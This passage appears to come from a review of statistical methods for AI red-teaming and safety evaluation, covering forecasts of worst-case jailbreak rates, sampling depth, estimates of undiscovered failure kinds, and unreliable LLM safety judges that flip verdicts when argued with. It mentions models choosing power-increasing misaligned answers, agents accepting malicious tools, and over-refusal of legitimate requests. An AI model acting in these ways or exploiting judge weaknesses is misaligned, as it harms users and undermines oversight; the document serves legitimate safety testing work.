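The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. The forecast for the worst of $n$ queries comes from extending the line to the score that only one query in $n$ should reach, $-(\ln n+b)/a$, and converting that score back to a probability.

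The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. The maximum of a large sample from almost any common distribution follows one of three shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives this line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it by analogy with how language models improve during training and by its good fit, but they don't prove that elicitation probabilities must behave this way.

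Suppose 1,000 test queries give a line on which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies that size by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
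| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Testers who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the worst of 100,000 such queries is forecast to succeed on 1.7% of attempts. An attacker who found that query would need about 180 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They divided the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were.

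They compared this with a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of $-\ln p$). The baseline underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, which is based on the ten largest scores. The bell curve depends mostly on typical queries, which are of little use for predicting the worst. More test data improved the tail method considerably but hardly improved the baseline.

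A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. If the 1.7% forecast in the example could be ten times too high or too low, the attacker might need anything from 17 attempts to about 1,800. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so if 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But a developer would not know beforehand whether its own miss was one of these.

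The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. This measure is closer to what a developer needs to know, but at 100 answers per query, a test set of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 answers.

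In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power, under 100,000 sets of developer instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. A developer with reassuring test results would want a forecast for cases where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, but in those cases the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

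The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool. In real deployments the distribution can shift, because attackers learn which approaches work and share them, and ordinary users put new models to new uses. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past usage or a small beta test, which should help more with ordinary users than with attackers. The method predicts how bad the worst query of the tested kind will be, but it can't predict kinds of failure that are missing from the pool. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, while Jones and colleagues note that real models handle billions of queries a day.

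At deployment scale, a harmful answer can be likely even when each query is unlikely to produce it. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues treat this total risk separately from the risk of individual queries, and find that it can be high even when no single query reliably produces the harmful answer.

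### Fifty answers to each prompt

Developers without access to word probabilities have to sample answers and need to know how many are enough. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapts a method from electronics, where engineers heat and vibrate components so that faults appear sooner. The method is to send the same prompt to a model many times, sometimes at higher sampling temperatures, and estimate how often the model fails.

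Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. A shallow test used three answers to each prompt, and a deeper one used 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In the shallow test, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the deeper test at temperature 0, Gemma failed on 19.5% of answers and GPT-OSS on 7.8%. At those rates, 100,000 similar queries would produce about 19,500 failures from Gemma and 7,800 from GPT-OSS.

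Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models, but the number of answers per prompt can't be the whole explanation. Averaging three answers instead of 100 makes a score noisier but doesn't systematically improve it. Under the study's own scoring rule, Gemma scores about 0.88 on the 100-answer results. The gap between that and its three-answer score of 0.978 is too large for chance, so something besides depth probably differed between the two tests. The share of prompts with no failures does change systematically with depth, and it was lower for every model in the deeper test. Like ASR@N, this share depends on how many times each prompt is tried.

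The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma fails 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS. The ratio rises to 11.4 if answers that avoid an explicit refusal also count, and falls to 2.5 if incoherent answers count too. Sampling more answers would make each ratio more precise, but it would not settle which one a developer should use.

According to Broadwater, the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and further sampling brings diminishing returns. This is reasonable for an average over the whole set, since 50 answers to each of 90 prompts is 4,500 answers, but it doesn't hold for a single prompt. If a prompt produces no failures in 50 answers, its estimated failure rate stays at zero throughout and looks settled. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is 13.9% after 20 answers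 and still 5.8% after 50.

A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 answers, but an attacker who sends it 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed. Lowering the 95% upper confidence bound on one prompt's failure rate to 1% takes 299 answers with no failures, the same number as for a whole test. Diminishing returns don't determine when to stop, so the tester has to choose the failure rate that matters and calculate the number of answers needed from it.

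Broadwater puts the cost of 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about 95 cents per model, including the automatic judge. At that price, 300 answers per prompt would cost less than $6, so for single-prompt tests like these there is little reason to stop at 50.

### Why a failure found by searching may not recur

Large tests have the opposite problem as well, since some prompts will look much worse than they are. Suppose testers try 100 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has the same failure rate of 5%. The chance that a given prompt fails at least three times is 1.15%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

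$$1-(1-0.0115)^{100} \approx 69\%.$$

The testers will probably find a prompt that seems to fail at least 30% of the time. If they run it ten more times, it has a 60% chance of never failing and only a 1.15% chance of failing three or more times again. Fewer failures in the new trials wouldn't mean the model had changed. The testers picked the prompt because it happened to fail often, and that chance result doesn't carry over to new trials.

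This can make a useless repair look effective. If a developer adjusts the model after finding this prompt, but to no effect, ten new trials will still show fewer failures 99% of the time. To test the repair, the developer should run new trials on both the old and new models and exclude the trials that led to the prompt's selection.

A selected failure rate should fall further on retesting when the prompts' true failure rates differ less. If all the prompts have the same true rate, the best estimate for the prompt that failed three times is still 5%. If their rates vary a little around 5% (a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95), the estimate is 7%. With the fitted values for Augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, which also average about 5% but have a much wider spread, it is 15%. Testers can therefore use the distribution they fitted for ASR@N to predict how far their highest measured failure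 rates will fall on retesting.

A search that stops at its first success has a similar problem. A prompt with a 1% elicitation probability may produce a harmful answer on the 80th attempt. Someone who tries to reproduce that answer with 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and might wrongly conclude that the original report was false. They need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The original answer, if correctly scored, still shows that the failure is possible, and the retest only measures how often it happens.

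### Retesting saved attacks

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, describe the problem from an attacker's side in *The Great Pretender*. A published attack might have a reported success rate of 80%, yet a prompt it produced might work only five times in ten. Both figures can be correct, because the first is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the second is the elicitation probability of one prompt. A reader who confuses them will expect saved prompts to be more reliable than they are.

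Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if it is judged harmful $k$ times in a row. They tested this with four attacks on five open-weight models, using two automatic judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points (the abstract says up to 30). The success rate of one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same. Keeping only prompts that had already received ten harmful verdicts in a row during the search raised the success rate on the later ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 points.

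The fall in the success rate came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, not from attacks ceasing to work on the model. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all of that randomness, the success rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. The stricter rule also throws out real successes, because a judge that correctly recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The fall therefore doesn't show that single verdicts overstate the success rate. The study doesn't establish how often a saved attack gets a new harmful answer from the model, and it didn't include the more heavily protected commercial models.

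The appendix does give the right formula for that question. If a request has success probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$, and the expected success rate is the average of $p^k$ over all requests. As $k$ grows, this average falls toward the share of requests that succeed every time. With the fitted values for GPT-4.1-mini, the two attacks from the first table compare as follows.

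| Measure over ten attempts | ADV-LLM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 49% | 50% |
| Average share that succeed | 27% | 15% |
| All ten succeed | 9% | 0.3% |

The attacks look equal by the first measure, but ADV-LLM is about 28 times as successful by the last. The right measure for a developer depends on the harm. If instructions are dangerous once anyone has them, one success is enough, so the developer should report ASR@N, with N set to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make before someone intervenes. If the harm requires the model to comply at every step of a long task, the chance of repeated success matters more. In either case, the testers should use the same judge throughout, collect new answers from the model, and decide how many to collect before seeing any.

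## Estimating the kinds of failure not yet found

Methods that forecast the worst of many queries can't predict a kind of failure that is missing from the test set. Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap insects and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't caught. Their methods apply to red-teaming if testers sort failures into kinds and count how often each kind occurs.

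### The chance that the next trial reveals a new kind

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials, with prompts drawn at random from the model's expected use, and 60 of them fail. The testers sort the failures into 12 kinds. Four kinds turned up once, two turned up twice, and the other six account for the remaining 52 failures. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of trials:

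$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{4}{1000}=0.4\%.$$

The testers should therefore expect a new kind of failure about once in 250 trials. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

To see why it works, take any one trial out of the record and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed a new kind only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, and this is true of four trials in the 1,000. More formally, let $p_i$ be the chance that a trial shows kind $i$. The average value of the estimate is

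$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

Each term is the chance that kind $i$ stays hidden for $n-1$ trials and then appears on trial $n$, so the sum is the chance that trial $n$ reveals a new kind of failure. The testers want the chance for trial $n+1$, which is slightly lower. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) puts the resulting bias at most at $1/n$, which is 0.1 percentage points here.

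Chance adds more error than this bias does. Rajaraman and colleagues derive a formula for the average squared error, which gives a typical error of about 0.28 points in this example. A guarantee that holds for any distribution of the kinds is far weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound that lets testers with 1,000 trials be 95% confident only that the estimate is within 16 points of the truth. They would need about 257,000 trials to be equally confident that it is within one point.

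An easier way to get a firm bound is to fix the list of 12 kinds of failure and then run fresh trials. Each fresh trial has the same unknown chance of producing a kind not on the list, so the rule of three applies. If 299 fresh trials produce no new kind, the 95% upper bound on that chance is 1%.

### What counts as one kind

The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the failures. The same 60 failures can give any of these answers:

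| How the testers sort the 60 failures | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next trial is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as one kind, "harmful answer" | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The four rare kinds merged into two pairs | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| As first sorted | 12 | 4 | 0.4% |
| One common kind split into ten, six of them seen once | 21 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Every failure as its own kind | 60 | 60 | 6.0% |

In the last row, the estimate is the failure rate. The estimate in each row is correct, but for a different question, so a developer who chooses the categories after seeing the results can also choose the estimate.

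*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives several definitions of a new kind of failure. The most useful for a release decision counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have dealt with it. Under this definition, two jailbreaks that the same filter blocks are one kind, however different they look.

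Li and colleagues also provide a bound that testers can check after every trial. It uses bets like those in the sequential tests described earlier, except that the tester loses money only when a trial reveals a new kind of failure. Most kinds found in the early trials are new, so a tester who bet everything from the first trial could lose nearly all of it before new kinds became less frequent. Li and colleagues therefore spread the stake over bets that start at different times.

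They tried this on recorded sessions of people using coding agents. A language model described what went wrong in each failed session, and clustering the descriptions gave 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of seeing a new kind in the next session was below 10%. That is a modest claim for so much testing, because at most about 21% of the sessions contained any failure, so the chance of a new kind was no higher than that even before testing began. Replacing most of the verified failure labels with an automatic judge's labels reduced the number of verified labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

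### Software testing as a search for species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the ecologists' estimators to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Crashes are rare, so Böhme counted the different paths the inputs took through the code, treating each as a species.

In his main example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a widely used image library. It tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash and found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had come up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. A first crash would have to be on a new path, so this is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input causes a crash. If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a much smaller upper bound,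 about one in 21 million, from the absence of crashes alone. The path count is more useful for measuring how much behaviour the fuzzer has yet to exercise. Testers who have found no failures in an AI agent could make the same kind of estimate by counting kinds of behaviour, harmful or not.

Böhme also estimated how many paths there were in total, using a formula that the ecologist Anne Chao developed for species. If $S$ kinds have turned up, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ twice, the estimated total is roughly

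$$S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

For the 12 kinds of failure in the first example, the formula gives 12 + 16/4 = 16, so about four kinds are still missing. It is accurate if the rare kinds are all about equally common, and otherwise tends to underestimate the total.

Such estimated totals can change a lot in a short time. For the image library, the formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, which was too high. After 24 hours it gave about 5,200, which was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 within a week.

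Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. But he had to use the estimate at 100 hours as the true value, and one program was still yielding thousands of new paths long after that. He calls the evaluation preliminary. A later paper, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), adds that the estimated risk applies only to an attacker with no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer.

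### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a situation once is rarely enough to show that a model handles it well. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore propose measuring how much of a system's use falls in situations that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in its data:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in use and $N_n(x)$ is how often it appears among $n$ samples. With $\tau=1$, this is the chance of meeting a situation that the data lack altogether, which Good–Turing estimates.

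Pal and colleagues calculated the blind-spot mass for motion data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. With a threshold of five, it was about 95% in both. They take the agreement as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The hospital figure means only about 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that came up at least five times, which is unsurprising in such a small sample. For the sensor data, the researchers reached 95% with an especially fine division into situations. On a public set of sensor data, they showed that the measure rises as they divide the same recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 situations. They also estimated each situation's probability as its share of the sample, which gives every unseen situation a probability of zero, so the published figures leave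 out the part that Good–Turing was designed to estimate, despite the paper's subtitle.

The threshold is still a good idea for safety testing. A developer could report what share of expected use falls in categories with fewer than, say, 300 trials, since fewer trials can't rule out a 1% failure rate even if no failures occur.

### Two teams and their overlap

Another way to estimate the total is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Ecologists call this capture–recapture, because they mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds. If it also found half of all the kinds there are, the total is

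$$\hat{N}=\frac{20\times15}{10}=30.$$

Together the teams have found 25 of an estimated 30 kinds, so about five remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the teams had seven kinds in common instead of ten, the estimated total would be 43.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how software companies can estimate how many faults they have not yet found. A code-review team records the faults it finds without fixing them, and the company checks how many of them the quality-assurance team finds again. The company can also plant faults. If testers catch seven of ten planted faults, they have probably caught about 70% of the real ones, provided that real faults are no harder to find. An AI developer could plant faults through training, as it does to make a positive control.

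Capture–recapture underestimates the total when both teams find the same kinds of failure easy to detect. Suppose there are 60 kinds, and both teams use the same methods, which give each team an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy kinds and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 40. Each team finds 20 kinds on average, and about 13 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 30, half the true number. Together the teams have found about 27 kinds, so they would conclude that three or four remain, when about 33 do. If the second team's methods made an unrelated set of kinds easy, the overlap would average 6.7 and the formula would give the correct total. If the teams divide the work between them, their lists overlap too little and the formula overestimates the total.

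Some faults are easier to find than others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examined reports on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Independent rediscovery was more common for some types of vulnerability than others, and more common for severe ones. Two red teams that have similar backgrounds and favour the same jailbreaks will probably underestimate how much they have missed.

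There may also be no meaningful total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are unlimited in practice. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known kinds of language-model failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If so, each tenfold increase in testing reveals the same number of new kinds. In the first example, a 0.4% chance of a new kind at trial 1,000 would mean about nine more kinds by trial 10,000 and another nine by trial 100,000, whereas Chao's formula gives about four more in total. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this by measuring how discoveries accumulate within one fixed setting. Good–Turing has an advantage over Chao's formula here because it estimates the chance of a new kind without assuming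 that the number of kinds is finite.

### Searches that adapt, and curves that flatten

All these estimates assume that testers draw every trial in the same way, which red-teamers don't do. Suppose the testers in the first example try to reproduce the four kinds of failure they had seen only once, and succeed with each. No kind now has a count of one, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 0.4% to zero, even though the testers have learned nothing about the kinds they haven't found.

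Li and colleagues' method can correct for adaptive choices if the testers know how much more or less often they drew each task than it would occur in use. A program that selects from a fixed list can record this, but a person inventing prompts can't. The correction also requires more trials. If the program draws one task in ten at random from expected use and chooses the rest freely, the method may need about 3,000 trials without a new kind of failure, instead of about 300, to bring the bound down to 1%.

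For human red-teamers, counting each campaign as one trial is simpler. If six kinds of failure each appeared in only one of ten independent campaigns, an eleventh campaign should find about 0.6 new kinds on average. Another option is to build the list of kinds with adaptive search, then use a random sample to estimate how often failures not on the list occur.

Adaptive search is worth these complications because fixed prompts can miss many failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which one language model writes each test and another scores the result. The system uses earlier results to choose the next risk category, favouring those that have produced failures or had little testing. For comparison, the researchers sent unchanged prompts from the same collection to the same models. Adaptive testing produced a higher failure rate in every model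 with a baseline. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where the fixed prompts produced almost no failures.

Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with every pairing of seven Challengers and seven Judges. The fixed prompts gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge, and the adaptive tests gave rates between 8.1% and 77%. In a separate run of 99 tests on another model, the first failure appeared on the 13th test, after the first 12 had covered each risk category once.

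These results show that a nearly clean run on fixed prompts can be badly misleading, but they don't show how many distinct kinds of failure the fixed prompts missed. An adaptive system can raise the failure rate it reports by returning to one weakness. In the agent tests, the system found that agents would accept malicious tools, then spent much of its budget on variations of that attack. The failures it found also include harmless ones, such as refusing a legitimate request. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rates describe what the search found, not how often a model fails in use, and that they have not tested the differences for statistical significance.

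A discovery curve, which plots the number of kinds found against the number of trials, can level off and then rise again, so testers who stop when it levels off may stop too early. In one of Böhme's campaigns on the image library, the fuzzer seemed to have run out of paths at about 2,000, but after about 65 hours it found some 500 more. He explains that such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds a particular value that the program needs before it will run the rest of its code. A red team could see a similar jump after finding a new way to phrase requests.

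The curves in the Kimi experiment also levelled off, though they showed failure rates rather than the number of kinds of failure. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the average rate across the seven Judges was 57.7% after 225 tests and 57.8% after 285. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimate had become stable. But with the same Judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final rate was 77% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 9.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 did. Testers who used only Claude as the Challenger could not have told from its results how much another Challenger would find. Testers should therefore try a different method, such as another Challenger, longer tasks or a team with other expertise, before they treat a flat curve as the end of the search. If new kinds of failure then appear quickly, the first method had reached its limit while other kinds remained to be found.

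### When one unseen kind outweighs the rest

Good–Turing estimates how often new kinds of failure will appear but not how much damage they will do. Suppose the 12 known kinds occur in 6% of uses and each occurrence does $100 of damage, an average of $6 per use. An undiscovered kind that occurs once in a million uses but does $100 million of damage costs an average of $100 per use. It would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind, and 1,000 trials would have a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

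Weighting failures by severity helps only if the weights reflect how much the failures differ in harm. CART gives each failure a risk score of up to 5, based on its severity, reach, reproducibility and the Judge's confidence. At full confidence, the worst possible failure scores less than three times as high as the mildest. Pal and colleagues offer a version of blind-spot mass that multiplies each situation's probability by a weight for the harm an error would do, with no upper limit on the weight. But they estimate the probability of an unseen situation as zero, so it contributes nothing, however large its weight.

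Testers can instead make a separate estimate for severe kinds of failure. If 1,000 trials have produced no severe failure, the Good–Turing estimate for severe kinds is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of a severe failure in a trial. That bound may be good enough for an agent that occasionally deletes a file, because the developer can restore the file and fix the fault. For software in general, Spring recommends putting more effort into fast repairs and resilient systems than into trying to find every flaw. Fast repairs offer much less protection against a failure that helps someone make a biological weapon, since they can't undo the first occurrence. For such harms, even a very low chance of a new kind of failure is not enough reason to stop searching, and the developer needs safeguards that would still work against an attack nobody has thought of.

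## Errors that more trials of the same kind do not remove

Testers can run enough trials, allow for the links between them and search widely for new kinds of failure, and still report a wrong rate because they scored the answers badly or tested under the wrong conditions. The average squared error of an observed failure rate has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+b^2.$$

Here $p$ is the rate the test would converge to with endless trials, $n$ is the number of independent trials, and $b$ is the systematic error, the difference between $p$ and the true rate. More trials shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

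### A judge with known faults

In most large tests an automatic judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer is unsafe. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers and misses 30% of unsafe ones. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the rate to which the test converges:

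$$p=s\,\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

If 1% of answers are unsafe, flagged answers make up 2.68% of the total, with 0.70% coming from unsafe answers and 1.98% from safe ones. About three in four flagged answers are therefore safe.

| Trials | Standard error (points) | Systematic error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.61 | 1.68 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
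| 100,000 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

After 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval will usually include the true rate of 1%. After 10,000, the interval will run from about 2.4% to 3.0% and almost never include the true rate, so the extra trials make the testers more confident in a wrong figure.

With this judge, the test overstates true failure rates below 6.25% and understates higher ones. A model that fails 20% of the time would appear to fail 15.6% of the time.

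A perfectly safe model would still get a rate of 2%, and so would fail any limit below that. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with this by moving the limit to $f+(s-f)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the original one. A limit of 1% on the true rate becomes a limit of 2.68% on the flagged rate. Testers can also correct the estimate itself, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

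$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

Both methods use values of $s$ and $f$ that testers estimate by having people label a sample of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval based on that sample. The sample is often the weakest part of the calculation. If the judge flags four of 200 answers that people labelled safe, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from 0.5% to 5.0%. The corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 3.1%, even if the testers know $s$ exactly and have run a million judged trials. Reducing this error to 0.2 percentage points would take about 10,400 labelled safe answers.

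People could instead read only the answers that the judge flagged. In 10,000 trials they would read 268 and confirm 70, which gives a rate of 0.7%. The other 30 unsafe answers are among the 9,732 that the judge passed. A reader would have to read about 970 of those answers, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is unsafe.

Missed failures matter most when the judge reports no failures. If a judge catches one unsafe answer in five, never flags a safe one, and flags nothing in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 2.9%, compared with 0.57% for a judge that catches every unsafe answer. If nobody has measured how many unsafe answers the judge catches, the result gives no upper bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, reaches the same conclusion about a reported rate of 0%.

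### Errors that differ between attacks and models

Correcting a test result for the judge's errors assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one labelled sample for several models depends on this assumption. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time and the judge catches 70% of each model's failures, but it flags 2% of the first model's safe answers and 4% of the second's. As trials are added, the measured failure rates will approach 2.68% and 4.66%. With about 1,400 trials of each model, testers would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even though the models are equally safe.

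Judges do seem to vary this much. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a review of noise in safety evaluations, compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million generated answers. Their success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Sampling error is tiny with so many answers, so the difference comes almost entirely from the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on answers produced by attacks, and found that many judges performed close to random guessing on some models. If a judge guesses at random, $s$ equals $f$, so the correction formula divides by zero.

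Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand whenever they introduce a new attack or defence. A check of that size is enough to expose a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time, but it is too small for a safety limit of 1%, because a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 safe answers could still wrongly flag up to 3% of all safe answers.

They also point out that false flags add up when an attacker gets many tries. If the model always refuses and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, the chance of at least one apparent success is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100, so extra trials make the error larger. Reading the apparent successes by hand removes this error, and there is only one to confirm for each request.

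### Judges that agree with themselves

Testers sometimes check an AI judge by running it twice on the same answers, which can't reveal a mistake the judge makes both times. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, gave two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 100 pairs of answers from general chat benchmarks and asked which answer in each pair was better. When they repeated the question, 2 of the 200 decisions changed. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of decisions flipped. When they told the judge that outside experts disagreed, 74% flipped.

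The researchers always argued against the judge's first decision, so the 49% isn't an error rate. In a second experiment, they chose which answer to argue for without regard to that decision. This time 19.4% of decisions flipped, and the judges moved towards the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider. Most tests never argue with the judge. For those tests, it is more relevant that the judges repeated their own decisions 99% of the time but agreed with human preferences 67% of the time. Both judges are old models and the task was not about safety, so the figures may not apply to current safety judges.

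Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small commercial models a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version meant the same as the old one. To separate the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness, the researchers also ran the original prompt three times. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of identical runs gave different verdicts, depending on the model.

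Moving the policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this baseline. Some flips were on borderline cases, but 18% to 43% were on clear cases with an equivalent policy, and the researchers call these flips unreasonable. Using six identical runs instead of three made the baseline for each case more reliable but changed the average baseline by at most 0.4 percentage points. In data collected at the same time, the unreasonable share of flips was 16% to 34% with three runs and 14% to 32% with six.

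Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did, yet 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. The share of unreasonable flips must therefore include some ordinary randomness, which testers could reduce by taking a majority vote over several runs. Flips beyond the rate seen when rerunning the same prompt are better evidence of a systematic effect. For the three judges that clearly showed one, these excess flips averaged 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts across the equivalent rewordings. An effect of that size hardly matters for a model that fails half the time, but it could easily determine whether a model meets a failure limit of 1%.

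No judge was best throughout. Of the four small models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second, so developers have to check their judge with the policy they use.

### What counts as a successful attack

Judges sometimes disagree because they apply different definitions of harm, not because one of them has made a mistake. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judge.

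The researchers then scored the same answers with eight methods from these papers, ranging from a search for refusal phrases to a detailed prompt for GPT-4o. The answers came from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which each received 520 harmful requests. An attack called GCG had added a computer-generated string of characters to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand.

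| Scoring method | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer and OpenAI Moderation makes it look more dangerous, while the human labels show little difference. HarmBench missed 14 harmful Llama 3 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human reader considered harmless. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If testers ran ten times as many requests and the error rates held, the two classifiers would give overwhelming evidence for opposite rankings.

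The eight methods agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that the human reader counted as successes. When successes are rare, judges can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree about most of the successes.

The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting a score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a score of 5 gave 1.3%.

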